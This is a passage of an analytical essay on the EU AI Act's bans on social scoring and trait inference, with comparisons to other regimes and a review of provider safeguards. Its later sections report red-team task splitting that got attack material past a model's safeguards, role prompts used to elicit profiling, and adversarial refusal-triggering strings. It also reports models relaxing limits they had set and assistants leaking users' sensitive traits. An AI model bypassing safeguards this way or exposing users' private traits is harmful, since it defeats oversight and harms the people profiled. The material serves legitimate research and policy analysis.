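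If a market surveillance authority investigates, the European Commission expects the provider and deployer to show that their scoring is legitimate. They would have to explain how the system works, what data it uses and where the data came from. This helps someone who suspects that a score counted against them but can't prove it, though only once an investigation has begun.

### Exploiting vulnerabilities and predicting crime

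Three other bans in Article 5 are relevant to trait inference. Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their particular social or economic circumstances. The ban applies only if the system distorts someone's behaviour, or is meant to, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's leaflet on this ban, *Forbudt brug af AI*, explains that the harm has to be serious, either for one person or because it affects many.

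A company that found people in debt and used a chatbot to talk them into ruinous loans could therefore break this ban. Just compiling a list of debtors would not break it, nor would persuading them to buy something harmless. It is unclear how far the ban protects people whose vulnerability is temporary. Debt is clearly an economic situation, but a recent bereavement is harder to classify.

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits and characteristics. The recital that explains the ban lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. The ban reflects the principle that people should answer for what they have done, not for a prediction based on who they are.

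The word "solely" narrows the ban on crime prediction. The ban does not apply when a system supports a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. FPF concludes that it leaves much crime forecasting legal. The ban also does not cover predictions about places or administrative offences, and authorities may treat a mistake on a benefit form as an administrative offence. The social scoring ban does not contain "solely", so it can apply to a score that is only part of the reason for a decision.

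### Why inferring politics from posts is not banned

Article 5(1)(g) comes closest to forbidding an inference itself. It bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to work out their politics, race, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation, but exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The ban does not require that anyone be treated worse, so a shop that used its cameras to guess customers' politics would break it even if it did nothing with the guesses.

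But the ban applies only to systems that use biometric data, which the Act defines as personal data produced by specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images or fingerprints. An ordinary comment on Reddit doesn't qualify. The Act's ban on inferring emotions at work and in education is also limited to biometric data, and according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner*, it does not cover the analysis of written text.

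Suppose a consultancy has a language model read a million people's comments and label each person left-wing or right-wing. The system doesn't exploit anyone's vulnerability, predict crimes, or use biometric data. It does classify people by inferred characteristics, which is part of the definition of social scoring, but it breaks that ban only if the labels lead to worse treatment or the consultancy built it for that purpose. No ban in Article 5 therefore covers the inference by itself.

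If the consultancy sold the labels to an employer who used them to reject left-wing applicants, the employer would very probably break the social scoring ban, and the consultancy might too. Using the labels to target political advertisements online would raise a separate problem, because a 2024 EU regulation prohibits profiling for that purpose based on special categories of personal data, such as political opinions. Even if the consultancy only kept the labels, it would have to comply with data protection law.

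Treating faces and text differently is hard to justify by the harm. A person whose employer learns their politics from their comments is no better off than one whose employer learns them from a photograph. One argument for the difference is that people choose what they write but can't choose their faces. This argument is weaker when the evidence is a remark about cars, since few people who write one mean to reveal their politics.

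### Fines and enforcement so far

Breaking one of the Article 5 bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. The rules on supervision and fines have applied since 2 August 2025, six months after the bans took effect.

FPF found that, by mid-2026, nobody had announced enforcement action over social scoring. This could mean that companies avoid the practice, that authorities are still getting organised, or that nobody notices the scoring. Published evidence doesn't show which.

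Denmark was the first member state to pass a law implementing the Act, on 8 May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation*. Denmark divided enforcement of the bans among several authorities. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's general guidance, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, lists social scoring, manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities among the agency's responsibilities. The Danish data protection authority supervises the bans on predicting crime and on biometric categorisation. Someone in Denmark whose politics an employer had inferred would therefore complain to the data protection authority if the employer had used a photograph, and to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen if it had rejected them over a score based on their posts.

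Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced in September 2026 that the agency had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, including in the telemarketing industry. These inspections may have had little to do with social scoring, because the agency also supervises the ban on inferring emotions at work, and call centres are an obvious market for tools that do this. *EU AI Act Shock* (Scott, 2026) describes dashboards that are supposed to read call centre staff's emotional state from their voices.

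The Dutch data protection authority asked the public about the EU AI Act's ban on social scoring. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks feedback on AI social scoring prohibition* reports that respondents saw risks of bias and discrimination even in scoring that complies with the Act, and did not think transparency alone could prevent unfair results.

The Commission also has to review the list of bans regularly. It published its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (European Commission, 2026), in May 2026. According to *The Commission reviewed its AI list* (Smith, 2026), the main finding was that no amendments were needed yet. There were no public cases on social scoring, so the Commission had little experience of how that ban works in practice.

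### Texas and UNESCO

Texas has a ban much like the EU's. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids government bodies to use AI to evaluate or classify people by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, whether known, inferred or predicted, with the intent of giving them a social score. As in the EU, the ban applies when the score leads or could lead to worse treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. The Texas ban also applies when the score infringes a constitutional or legal right.

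The Texas ban is wider in one respect, since it doesn't require the evaluation to extend over a period of time. But it requires an intent to assign a score, and it applies only to state and local government. A private letting agency in Houston could rate applicants on their posts without breaking the ban, though it might break other laws, such as those on housing discrimination. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and offenders must first get 60 days to correct a violation.

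UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which 193 member states approved in November 2021, says that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. It sets no conditions about context or proportion, so its wording is the broadest of the three. But it is a recommendation, with no fines and no authority to enforce it, and it does not define social scoring.

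### China's social credit system

China's social credit system, the usual example of what these bans are meant to prevent, has never included a single national score for every citizen. The government's 2014 plan brought together many projects for making companies and people keep their promises, pay their debts and follow regulations. Much of the system consists of records and blacklists that different authorities keep, and a large part of it concerns companies.

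The measure that affects individuals most is the Supreme People's Court's blacklist, which dates from 2013. It lists people who have failed to comply with a court judgment, typically by not paying a debt they could afford. People on the list can't buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains. China's National Public Credit Information Center reported that authorities had blocked plane ticket purchases 17.5 million times by the end of 2018.

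Some Chinese cities have tried giving residents points. In Rongcheng, people started with 1,000 points, gained more for good deeds such as volunteering and lost some for offences such as traffic violations. These local schemes varied, and many had little effect on daily life. In December 2020 the central government told authorities that they needed a legal basis for recording people's conduct and punishing them for it. Sesame Credit, which foreign reports often confuse with the state system, is a commercial score from Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay. It gives users with high scores benefits such as rentals without a deposit.

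The EU's ban would fit China's actual system less well than one might expect. Keeping someone off a plane because of an unpaid debt is arguably worse treatment in an unrelated context, but a court that puts a debtor on a list because of a judgment is not using an AI system to evaluate anybody, so Article 5 would not apply. The Commission gives the example of a government that monitors its citizens' social lives, purchases and online activity, and then limits their access to loans, homes and jobs. This is closer to the popular image of China's system than to the system itself. Language models would make the system in the Commission's example easier to build, because they can turn ordinary text into ratings that officials once had to compile by hand.

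### US screening of social media posts

The US federal government uses people's posts to help decide who may enter or stay in the country. Since 2019 the State Department has asked nearly all visa applicants for the social media usernames they used in the previous five years. In June 2025 it told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their profiles public. In August 2025 the immigration service, USCIS, announced that it would look for anti-American views when deciding applications for benefits such as permanent residence.

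The news site Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was using AI to review the accounts of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas, under a programme called "Catch and Revoke". The department has not published how accurate the reviews are. When a trait is rare, even an accurate system produces many false alarms. If one in 1,000 of a million visa holders supported Hamas, and a system correctly classified 95% of supporters and 95% of non-supporters, fewer than one in 50 of the people it flagged would be supporters. A human reviewer might catch many of the mistakes, but could also misread sarcasm or treat criticism of Israel as support for Hamas.

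In October 2025, three American trade unions sued over the monitoring of visa holders' social media posts, arguing that it makes people afraid to speak. This harm can occur even if nobody receives a bad score. For example, someone might delete their comments before applying for a visa because of what a model might infer from them, whether or not a model ever reads them.

If an EU government did the same, the social scoring ban could apply, since posts about politics come from a different context than a visa application. The government would probably reply that immigration law allows it to consider the posts, or that the screening serves national security, which the AI Act does not cover. The Texas ban does not cover visa decisions, because they are federal and the ban binds only state and local bodies.

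## How a ban on uses applies to a general-purpose model

When a software firm sells a program that rates tenants, both the firm and the letting agencies that buy it know its purpose, and an authority could act against either. A chatbot's provider built it for general use, such as planning holidays and correcting spelling, and may not know that one of its many customers uses it to rate tenants. Article 5(1)(c) covers placing a system on the market as well as using it, so the provider's legal position depends on how much it must do to prevent misuse by its customers.

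### What the European Commission expects of providers

The European Commission covers general-purpose systems in paragraphs 39 to 41 of its Guidelines. In paragraph 39, it applies the bans to every AI system, whether designed for one purpose or many, and asks each company to take the precautions it is best placed to take.

Under paragraph 40, deployers must not use a system in a banned way or bypass the provider's safeguards. Providers must not release a system that is "reasonably likely" to behave, or be directly used, in a banned way. They should build in effective, verifiable safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate. They should also exclude banned uses in their terms of use and tell customers what human oversight the system needs.

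"Reasonably likely" is hard to apply to a system with millions of users. Some of them will almost certainly try to score people illegally, so if one such user were enough to trigger the ban, nobody could lawfully sell a general chatbot in the EU. The Commission avoids this result by looking at the provider's precautions, but these paragraphs set no threshold for misuse.

According to paragraph 41, a provider can sometimes do little beyond giving instructions and restricting certain uses. The Commission's example is a general-purpose system that can recognise emotions. Employers must not use it to recognise their staff's emotions except for medical or safety reasons, but the provider may not know who is using it or why. The provider can forbid this use in its terms, and it should act if it learns, perhaps from a complaint or from checks on a platform it runs, that a particular customer is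 breaking them. Its monitoring must not turn into general monitoring of what customers do.

A footnote lists the bans that paragraph 41 mainly concerns, including those on emotion recognition and crime prediction but not the one on social scoring. On a strict reading, the Commission therefore expects providers to do more about social scoring than about emotion recognition. But social scoring is hardly easier for a provider to recognise, because the ban depends partly on how somebody treats the person afterwards, which the provider can't see.

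A deployer who misuses a system breaks the ban even if the provider's terms forbade the misuse or the provider could not have foreseen it.

These three paragraphs come from the draft Guidelines that the Commission approved on 4 February 2025. It formally adopted the Guidelines that July, and *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives 29 July as the date they became available in all official EU languages. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), an Italian legal summary of the adopted version, describes the same duties, under which providers of general-purpose systems should adopt safeguards, usage restrictions and instructions, and deployers must not bypass them.

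Article 5(1)(c) does not mention safeguards. The Commission derives the provider's duty from the words "placing on the market" and "putting into service", and a court could give those words less weight. The Commission also says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are high, and a provider could quote that statement in its defence.

### One request from five users

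Suppose five users each give a language model several years of applicants' public posts and the instruction "rate these applicants' reliability from their posts", then turn away everyone with a low rating. A welfare office is awarding hardship grants, a landlord is letting a flat, an employer is filling a job, an intelligence agency is hiring people who will handle state secrets, and a private person is looking for a flatmate. The employer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, and the landlord and the private person use an ordinary chatbot.

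| User | Does the social scoring ban apply to them? | Who might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare office | Yes | Applicants, auditors or courts, if the office has to explain its decisions |
| Landlord | Yes, probably even with a single flat | The chatbot's provider, if it checks |
| Employer | Yes | Somebody inside the company |
| Intelligence agency | No, if national security is the only purpose | Whoever oversees the intelligence services |
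| Private person | No | Practically nobody |

The welfare office is closest to the cases the Commission had in mind. The Bundesnetzagentur also illustrates the social scoring ban with a welfare agency that estimates benefit fraud from data unrelated to the claim. If a caseworker follows the office's procedures, the office, not the caseworker, is the deployer. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if the ratings did not affect them. Such grounds may be hard to find, since in the Dutch childcare case even the staff who checked applications didn't know the scores. Each member state also decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, so in some countries the office might not be fined at all.

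A rule about "deployers" can apply to the landlord as well as to companies, because the European Commission counts any activity as professional if a person regularly gains an economic benefit from it, and rent is a regular benefit. The chatbot's provider receives the posts and the instruction, so it could in principle notice this use. But it would see only a request for ratings, and would not know whether the landlord rejected anybody, or whether the user was a landlord at all rather than a journalist testing how chatbots rate tenants.

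The rejected applicant would also have to work out where to complain. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. National authorities supervise most deployers. An applicant in Lyon would complain to a French authority about the landlord and to the AI Office in Brussels about the chatbot. Some countries divide national supervision further. FPF describes an Irish bill from February 2026 that would assign enforcement of different bans to the central bank, the workplace relations body, the media regulator and the data protection authority.

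The employer's case is the hardest for outsiders to see, because the posts and ratings never leave its computers. The developer of the open-weight model can't monitor the requests or cut the employer off. The Act exempts many open-source systems, but not those that fall under Article 5. But the developer released a model, and FPF points out that the Guidelines apply the bans to systems built on models. An employer that adds software to rate applicants is probably the provider of the resulting system as well as its deployer.

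The employer might say it was only testing the ratings. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a system goes into service, but the Commission treats in-house development and deployment as putting a system into service. FPF thinks this overlap needs clarifying. The defence would be weak once the ratings had influenced a real hiring decision, but the employer would need it only if a recruiter reported the practice or an inspector examined the computers.

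A recruiter might also paste applicants' posts into a personal chatbot account against company policy. The Commission says that employees who act within their employer's procedures and under its control are not deployers, but it doesn't say who the deployer is when an employee ignores those procedures. The exclusion for personal use would not apply because the recruiter is using the chatbot for work, so an authority could plausibly treat the recruiter as the deployer.

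The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Vetting people for access to state secrets probably qualifies. The exclusion depends on the purpose, not the institution, so it would also cover a private contractor that rated applicants for a security agency. It would no longer apply if the agency gave the system to the police for ordinary law enforcement. A government also can't escape the Act just by citing national security. The EU's Court of Justice takes the term to mean protecting the essential functions of the state against threats such as terrorism, and excludes road safety and the administration of justice. If the agency bought its system from a company that also sells it to police forces, that company must still comply as a provider.

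Other laws still limit what the agency may do, but the authorities that enforce the AI Act have no role, and the applicants are unlikely to learn why the agency rejected them.

A private person who uses a chatbot to choose a flatmate has no duties as a deployer, because that is a purely personal activity. An owner who lets a spare room for income would probably have a deployer's duties, as a landlord does. The Commission doesn't regard crimes as purely personal, so a stalker who profiles a victim can't rely on the exclusion for personal activities. The chatbot's provider has the same duties whoever the user is.

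One person's choice of flatmate affects few people, but thousands may ask the same few chatbots for help choosing. The models' shared prejudices, such as those against African American English, would then affect the same applicants repeatedly. Somebody who writes in such a dialect could be turned down for many rooms without any of the people who rejected them breaking the ban.

### When the data cover a single moment

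If the users pasted in one letter from each applicant instead of several years of posts, the ban would probably not apply in any of these cases, because the evaluation would no longer cover "a certain period of time". The model would still do the same work, and applicants would still lose the same flats and jobs.

This condition does little to separate intrusive scoring from harmless scoring. Suppose the employer has a chatbot interview each applicant for half an hour. Models estimate personality better from answers to well-chosen questions than from ordinary posts, so the employer could learn more from that half hour than from years of posts. The Commission's warning against evading the condition would not help the applicants, because an employer who only wanted an interview isn't evading it.

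The Act also classes many AI systems used in recruitment and in deciding on public benefits as high-risk, so they must meet requirements on data quality, transparency and human oversight even when their use is legal. The 2026 amendments postponed these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A recruitment tool on the market by then won't have to meet them until its design changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to launch early and change little.

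The Act also excludes researchers who test how well models infer traits, if their system serves only scientific research. The exclusion does not cover a system that is later put on the market, and the Act has separate rules for testing in real-world conditions.

### Whether to ban uses or restrict abilities

According to a Council of the European Union document from the negotiations over the AI Act, the Council proposed rules for general-purpose systems. The Parliament also wanted requirements for the underlying models before anyone built them into a system. The final Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, but none forbids a model to infer traits, so the Act limits trait inference mostly through its bans on uses.

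In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) predicted that vendors would get around the ban on manipulative systems in the Commission's first draft by selling general-purpose systems for customers to configure. The ban covered systems "intended" to distort behaviour, and few vendors would admit to that intention. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius compared such vendors to companies that sell phone-spying software as a way for parents to keep track of their children.

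The argument applies even more strongly to social scoring today, because a customer can now configure a chatbot with one sentence. The Commission's "reasonably likely" standard partly addresses the argument, since an authority can apply it without proving what the provider intended. But the standard appears in non-binding guidance, and a provider can reply that better safeguards were not feasible.

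Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also predicted that nobody would clearly be liable for a score. Vendors would blame their customers for the outcome, and customers would say that the score hadn't fully determined the decision. The Commission reads the final ban to mean that showing a person made the final choice isn't enough for a customer to escape it. But somebody still has to prove how much the score counted, which is very hard when, for example, a landlord tells an inspector that they simply preferred another applicant.

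Another problem arises when one organisation classifies people and another uses the classification to harm them. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius call this a "dual use" problem, in which the same product can be useful or harmful depending on who has it, and say that the draft did not deal with it. They asked whether LinkedIn would be liable if it offered everybody a ranking of freelancers by trustworthiness and a public body then relied on it. The final ban also covers private companies, so LinkedIn could be liable, depending on whether the ranking used unrelated data and whether LinkedIn designed it to put some freelancers at a disadvantage or could expect it to.

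The ban works only if somebody notices the scoring. Suppose that rating tenants saves a letting agency €2,000 a year and that the fine for an agency of its size would be €50,000. The expected fine exceeds the saving only if the agency thinks it has more than a 4% chance of being caught by an authority each year. Authorities had taken no public enforcement action over social scoring by mid-2026, so few agencies would put the chance that high.

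The argument for banning uses is that the harm comes from what somebody does with an inference, which the model can't observe. The five users typed the same sentence. A model that refused all of them would also have to refuse somebody who wanted to know what strangers could infer from their own posts, or a historian trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. A model that tried to tell the users apart would have to rely on what they said about themselves, and a landlord could lie.

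A ban on uses also covers scoring that involves no language model. Restricting what chatbots can infer would not have affected the Dutch risk model or the 2013 predictions from Facebook Likes. The ban extends to newer systems without an amendment. The European Commission says the Act's rules for AI systems apply to AI agents too, so the ban would cover an agent that searched for the applicants' accounts by itself.

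A ban on uses also binds an employer who runs an open-weight model, whose use of it no provider can control. If a recruiter reports the practice, an authority can apply the law, even though nothing in the model prevented the scoring.

Supporters of the ban are mostly right that the use is the proper thing to forbid, but the critics' doubts about enforcement are largely justified. The ban should work best against products that vendors advertise and against large organisations, where many people know how decisions are made. For example, a company could hardly market a tool across the EU for rating tenants by their social media posts without attracting complaints. That would help stop such scoring from becoming a normal part of renting a flat, although individual landlords could still do it themselves with a chatbot.

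### The ban on "nudification" systems

The EU has since added bans with a different design to Article 5. They prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that generate realistic intimate images, videos or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The European Parliament and Council added them in response to an incident in early 2026, when Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced thousands of nude images of people, including minors, at users' request, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

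Here the output is the main test. An authority doesn't have to show that anybody treated the person in the picture worse or used data from an unrelated context. It also doesn't have to prove significant harm, as it would under the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities.

A provider breaks the ban if it releases a system intended to make such material. It also breaks the ban if it releases a system for other purposes without reasonable and adequate safeguards, and such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical modification. An ordinary image generator therefore remains legal if its safeguards are good enough. The lawmakers list filters, refusal training, removing unsuitable training data and detecting abuse among the possible safeguards. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to make such material on purpose,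 so an accidental image does not count.

The lawmakers say explicitly that providers may keep developing the technical ability to generate images, so the nudification ban, like the social scoring ban, leaves the underlying ability legal. The two bans differ mainly in how much they require of providers before release and in where the requirement appears. The Act itself requires providers to install safeguards against nude images, while their duty to install safeguards against social scoring depends on the Commission's reading of Article 5.

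Authorities can also find the banned products more easily. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that on the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about such apps. Such an app has to be visible to attract customers, while the landlord can use an ordinary chatbot without attracting attention.

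Enforcement may still be uneven. In November 2026, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the new ban, according to The Brussels Times. If those countries have no working authority for this ban, they may have none for the ban on social scoring either.

The same design would be difficult to apply to trait inference. Software can recognise that an image shows a naked person, whoever asked for it. But a reliability rating may be just the number 4, and the same number could appear in a lawful assessment of somebody's record of paying rent. Even an image doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so providers of systems intended to make intimate images must have a reliable way to collect and prove consent. Other providers can block such images altogether and lose little, because few of their customers have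 a legitimate need for them.

Blocking every inference about people would remove far more useful behavior. For example, a chatbot makes such an inference when it explains a term because its user seems to be a beginner. Trait inference is also a foreseeable and reproducible result of using any capable language model. If lawmakers applied the nudification test to it, every provider would need reasonable and adequate safeguards to comply, and someone would have to define those safeguards for a task that resembles ordinary reading.

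A narrower ban might be workable. Lawmakers could extend the existing ban on inferring politics or sexual orientation from biometric data to systems that infer these traits about identifiable private people from their writing. A provider could recognise a request for somebody's sexual orientation more easily than a request for an illegal reliability rating. Users could still ask indirect questions, such as which party's rally a person would enjoy. The ban would also need exceptions for uses such as opinion polls.

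## Limits built into models and set by their providers

A provider can limit profiling before a court settles its legal duties. It can train its model to refuse, or forbid profiling in its terms and close the accounts of customers who do it anyway.

### Training a model to refuse

Providers usually train a model to refuse requests that break their rules by rewarding refusals late in training. In 2023 this did almost nothing to prevent trait inference. Meta's and OpenAI's models never refused the profiling prompt that Staab and colleagues gave them, while Anthropic's refused 2.8% of the time and Google's 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals concerned comments on sensitive topics such as domestic violence, so a filter unrelated to profiling may explain them.

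A request to guess where somebody lives looks less harmful than a request for bomb-making instructions. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) write in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* that such requests still pass through safety filters without being refused. *InferPriv*, a benchmark from October 2026, depends on the model not refusing. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna that it was an adversarial agent trying to infer private attributes of a message's sender, and it supplied the guesses.

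Models are more likely to refuse overt surveillance. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 in conversations in which a simulated user gradually steered it towards tracking people. The model drew up a taxonomy for profiling but declined to use it to classify social media posts. The user could still paste the taxonomy into a model less likely to refuse.

Refusal rates also depend on how customers reach the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas. The model responded harmlessly 94.7% of the time through the API, which software firms would use to build it into their own products, such as a tenant-rating tool. In Anthropic's chat app, where standing instructions guide the model, the rate was 99.5%. Harmful responses were thus about 11 times as common through the API.

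The same model did worse than its predecessor in longer conversations about tracking and surveillance. Anthropic's reviewers found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, or relaxed a limit it had already set. The app's instructions and Anthropic's other safeguards reduced these problems.

Anthropic also gives models control of a computer and asks them to carry out 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance and unauthorised data collection, harmful content, and large-scale abuse. According to a summary by Anthropic (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused 93.8% of the tasks and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7%, while the newer Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each refused 79.5%. The tests left out the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products. Because the results combine all three areas, they don't show how often the models refuse surveillance tasks. They also don't show how often the models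 would refuse a landlord who pastes in some posts and asks what the writer is like.

A determined profiler can also split the work into steps that look harmless. Lermen and colleagues think that refusals might help somewhat against their method of identifying pseudonymous users, but the method consists mostly of ordinary tasks such as summarising profiles.

Even Fable 5.1's much stricter safeguards against cyberattacks have this weakness. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get working attacks out of the model. In ten sessions they got useful material by splitting the task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow. Four of those sessions led to a working attack, though only with the help of a weaker model. Profiling is easier to split up than hacking, because a request to summarise somebody's comments already looks harmless.

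*Retrieval-Confused Generation is a Good Defender for Privacy Violation Attack* (2025) proposes that providers mislead profilers instead of refusing them. The proposed system has a language model rewrite texts to change the clues about their writers, then uses the altered texts to lead the profiler's model to wrong answers. This could protect someone from a stalker who wants to know their home town. It could also harm the landlord's applicants, who might lose a flat because of traits the system made up.

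### Removing the ability

A model that couldn't infer traits wouldn't need to refuse requests to do so. Developers can try to remove an ability by filtering the training data or by "unlearning", which is further training meant to suppress particular knowledge. Both methods need a clear boundary around what to remove, and trait inference doesn't have one. A model that knows enough about Scotland to help a family move there can also infer the invented Glasgow writer's location.

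Yan and colleagues conclude that providers can't weaken the reasoning behind trait inference without making their models less useful. In some cases the loss would be dangerous. Anthropic trains its models to detect distress in what users write and to point those users towards helplines or friends. It also tests whether a model still takes an early sign of distress into account later in the conversation, such as a user's remark that they have been laid off. Doing this well requires the model to infer a vulnerability from a passing remark.

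Anthropic has good reason to improve this ability. In the longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Sonnet 5 responded appropriately from start to finish 63% of the time through the API, compared with 90% in the app.

It is easier to train a model not to jump to conclusions. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering describes two people who differ in a trait such as age, and asks, for example, which of them was forgetful. When the text didn't say, Mythos 5.1 correctly answered every time that it couldn't tell. When the text did say, the model was right 89.9% of the time. If the true answer matched a stereotype, it was slightly more likely to say that it couldn't tell, so caution about people can make a model miss what a text states. A perfect score on the questions that can't be answered from the text doesn't mean that a model will refuse when a user asks for its three best guesses.

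### Rewriting the text

Writers who don't want to rely on providers can change their own text. Staab and colleagues tested a commercial anonymiser and showed that masking names and places isn't enough, so newer tools have a language model rewrite the whole text. The Glasgow writer's second comment might become "Just finished a night shift and it's my turn to clean the stairs." The rewrite removes the hospital and the Scottish word "close" but still reveals that the writer works nights.

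Yan and colleagues developed a tool that finds the words to change by prompting a small open-weight model with a question about a trait and measuring the model's attention to each word of the text just before it answers. A second model then guesses the trait and explains its reasoning step by step. A rewriter uses the most important words and the explanation to edit the text and break the chain of reasoning. The tool repeats the process on the edited text.

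The researchers tested the tool on SynthPAI, the collection of comments by invented people, with GPT-4o as the rewriter. The table gives the share of traits that each model inferred correctly. Staab and colleagues' earlier rewriter uses a model's guesses as feedback but doesn't pick out individual words.

| Model doing the profiling | Original text | Earlier rewriter | New rewriter | New rewriter plus added string |
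|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.6% | 41.9% | 33.9% | not available |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.5% | 43.9% | 34.7% | not available |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.5% | 35.3% | 30.7% | 0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 44.6% | 30.9% | 28.1% | 0.1% |

Rewriting roughly halved the accuracy of the two strongest models, which still got about one trait in three right. Rewriting protects some traits much better than others. In a separate test with Llama 2 13B, accuracy fell from 74% to 7% for location but only from 51% to 41% for income and from 79% to 53% for gender. A model choosing between two or five answers will often be right even if the text gives little evidence of the trait.

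The last column adds a second defence, a short string of characters at the end of the text that makes a model refuse. To find one, the researchers started with a handwritten phrase and randomly replaced parts of it up to 10,000 times, keeping the changes that made the model more likely to begin its reply with "I", followed by "cannot" or "apologize". This search requires access to the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, so they could run it only on open-weight models.

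A profiler who replaced every refusal with a random guess would still be right about 14% to 16% of the time. Qwen 2.5, which follows instructions very closely, tended to name a trait even after starting to refuse, so the researchers searched for strings that made it give a wrong answer instead. Strings tuned on some Llama models also worked on others, but nobody can tune one for a future model. A profiler could also delete the strings after noticing the same odd characters at the end of somebody's comments.

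Rewriting also changes what the writer said. Yan and colleagues had a language model score the rewritten texts for meaning, readability and invented content. With GPT-4o as the rewriter, their tool scored 86.7 out of 100 and the earlier one 88.3. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the scores were 80.8 and 91.7, so the tool with stronger privacy protection preserved less of the original text. Someone who posts on a forum to joke with other Glaswegians may also want to keep the wording that shows where they live.

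These tools also protect only people who know about the risk and use them before posting. They do little for an applicant whose old comments a landlord has already copied.

### What an assistant's own messages give away

A model can also reveal its user's traits to other people without being asked to infer anything. Personal assistants now remember information about their users and write to hotels, colleagues and restaurants for them. An assistant that knows its user has diabetes might ask a travel coordinator for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The coordinator can infer the diabetes even though the message never mentions it.

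Huang and colleagues invented ten users and stored 27 everyday facts about each in the assistant's memory. They then added three records pointing to one sensitive trait, such as diabetes, pregnancy, religion or money trouble, and gave the assistant a routine request, for example about flights or a company dinner. They counted only cases in which the assistant could fulfil the request without acting on the sensitive records.

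Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read only the reply and offered up to three guesses about the sender. To correct for lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted the rate at which Luna named the trait when the records were missing. They also ran every test with an extra instruction not to overshare sensitive information.

| Assistant | Trait named in reply | Trait guessed from reply | Named, with privacy instruction | Guessed, with privacy instruction |
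|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

With the privacy instruction, three of the assistants almost never named the trait, but their replies still revealed it in 16% to 25% of cases. More reasoning didn't help GPT-6.1 Sol much once it had the instruction. Deleting the name of the condition from its memory made no real difference, because the remaining details, such as a purchase of insulin, still shaped its requests.

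These figures overstate the risk from a single message. The researchers sampled five replies for each case and counted a leak if any revealed the trait. A busy hotel clerk is also less likely to speculate than a model instructed to do so. But a hotel chain could have a model read every message it receives.

Many of the clues came from requests that the assistant added unprompted. Huang and colleagues suggest that the assistant could ask whether the room has a fridge without mentioning medication, and get the user's approval before sending anything revealing. A separate model could also check each reply, or remove irrelevant records before the assistant writes it. These measures would be easier to introduce than a general refusal to infer traits, because the assistant works for the person whose privacy is at stake.

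### Usage policies and closed accounts

Providers also tell customers what they may not do with a model. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reproduces a usage policy that closely follows several bans in Article 5 of the AI Act, including the ban on classifying people by their social behaviour.

Some policies are stricter than the Act. In October 2025 OpenAI's usage policies also ruled out profiling people and inferring sensitive attributes about them. As written, this covers the consultancy that labels a million people left-wing or right-wing, which no ban in Article 5 covers. Anthropic's policy forbids customers from scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without their knowledge or consent. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compares several providers' terms and finds that Anthropic's also cover tracking people's location or emotional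 state, while Google's have one clause on monitoring people without consent.

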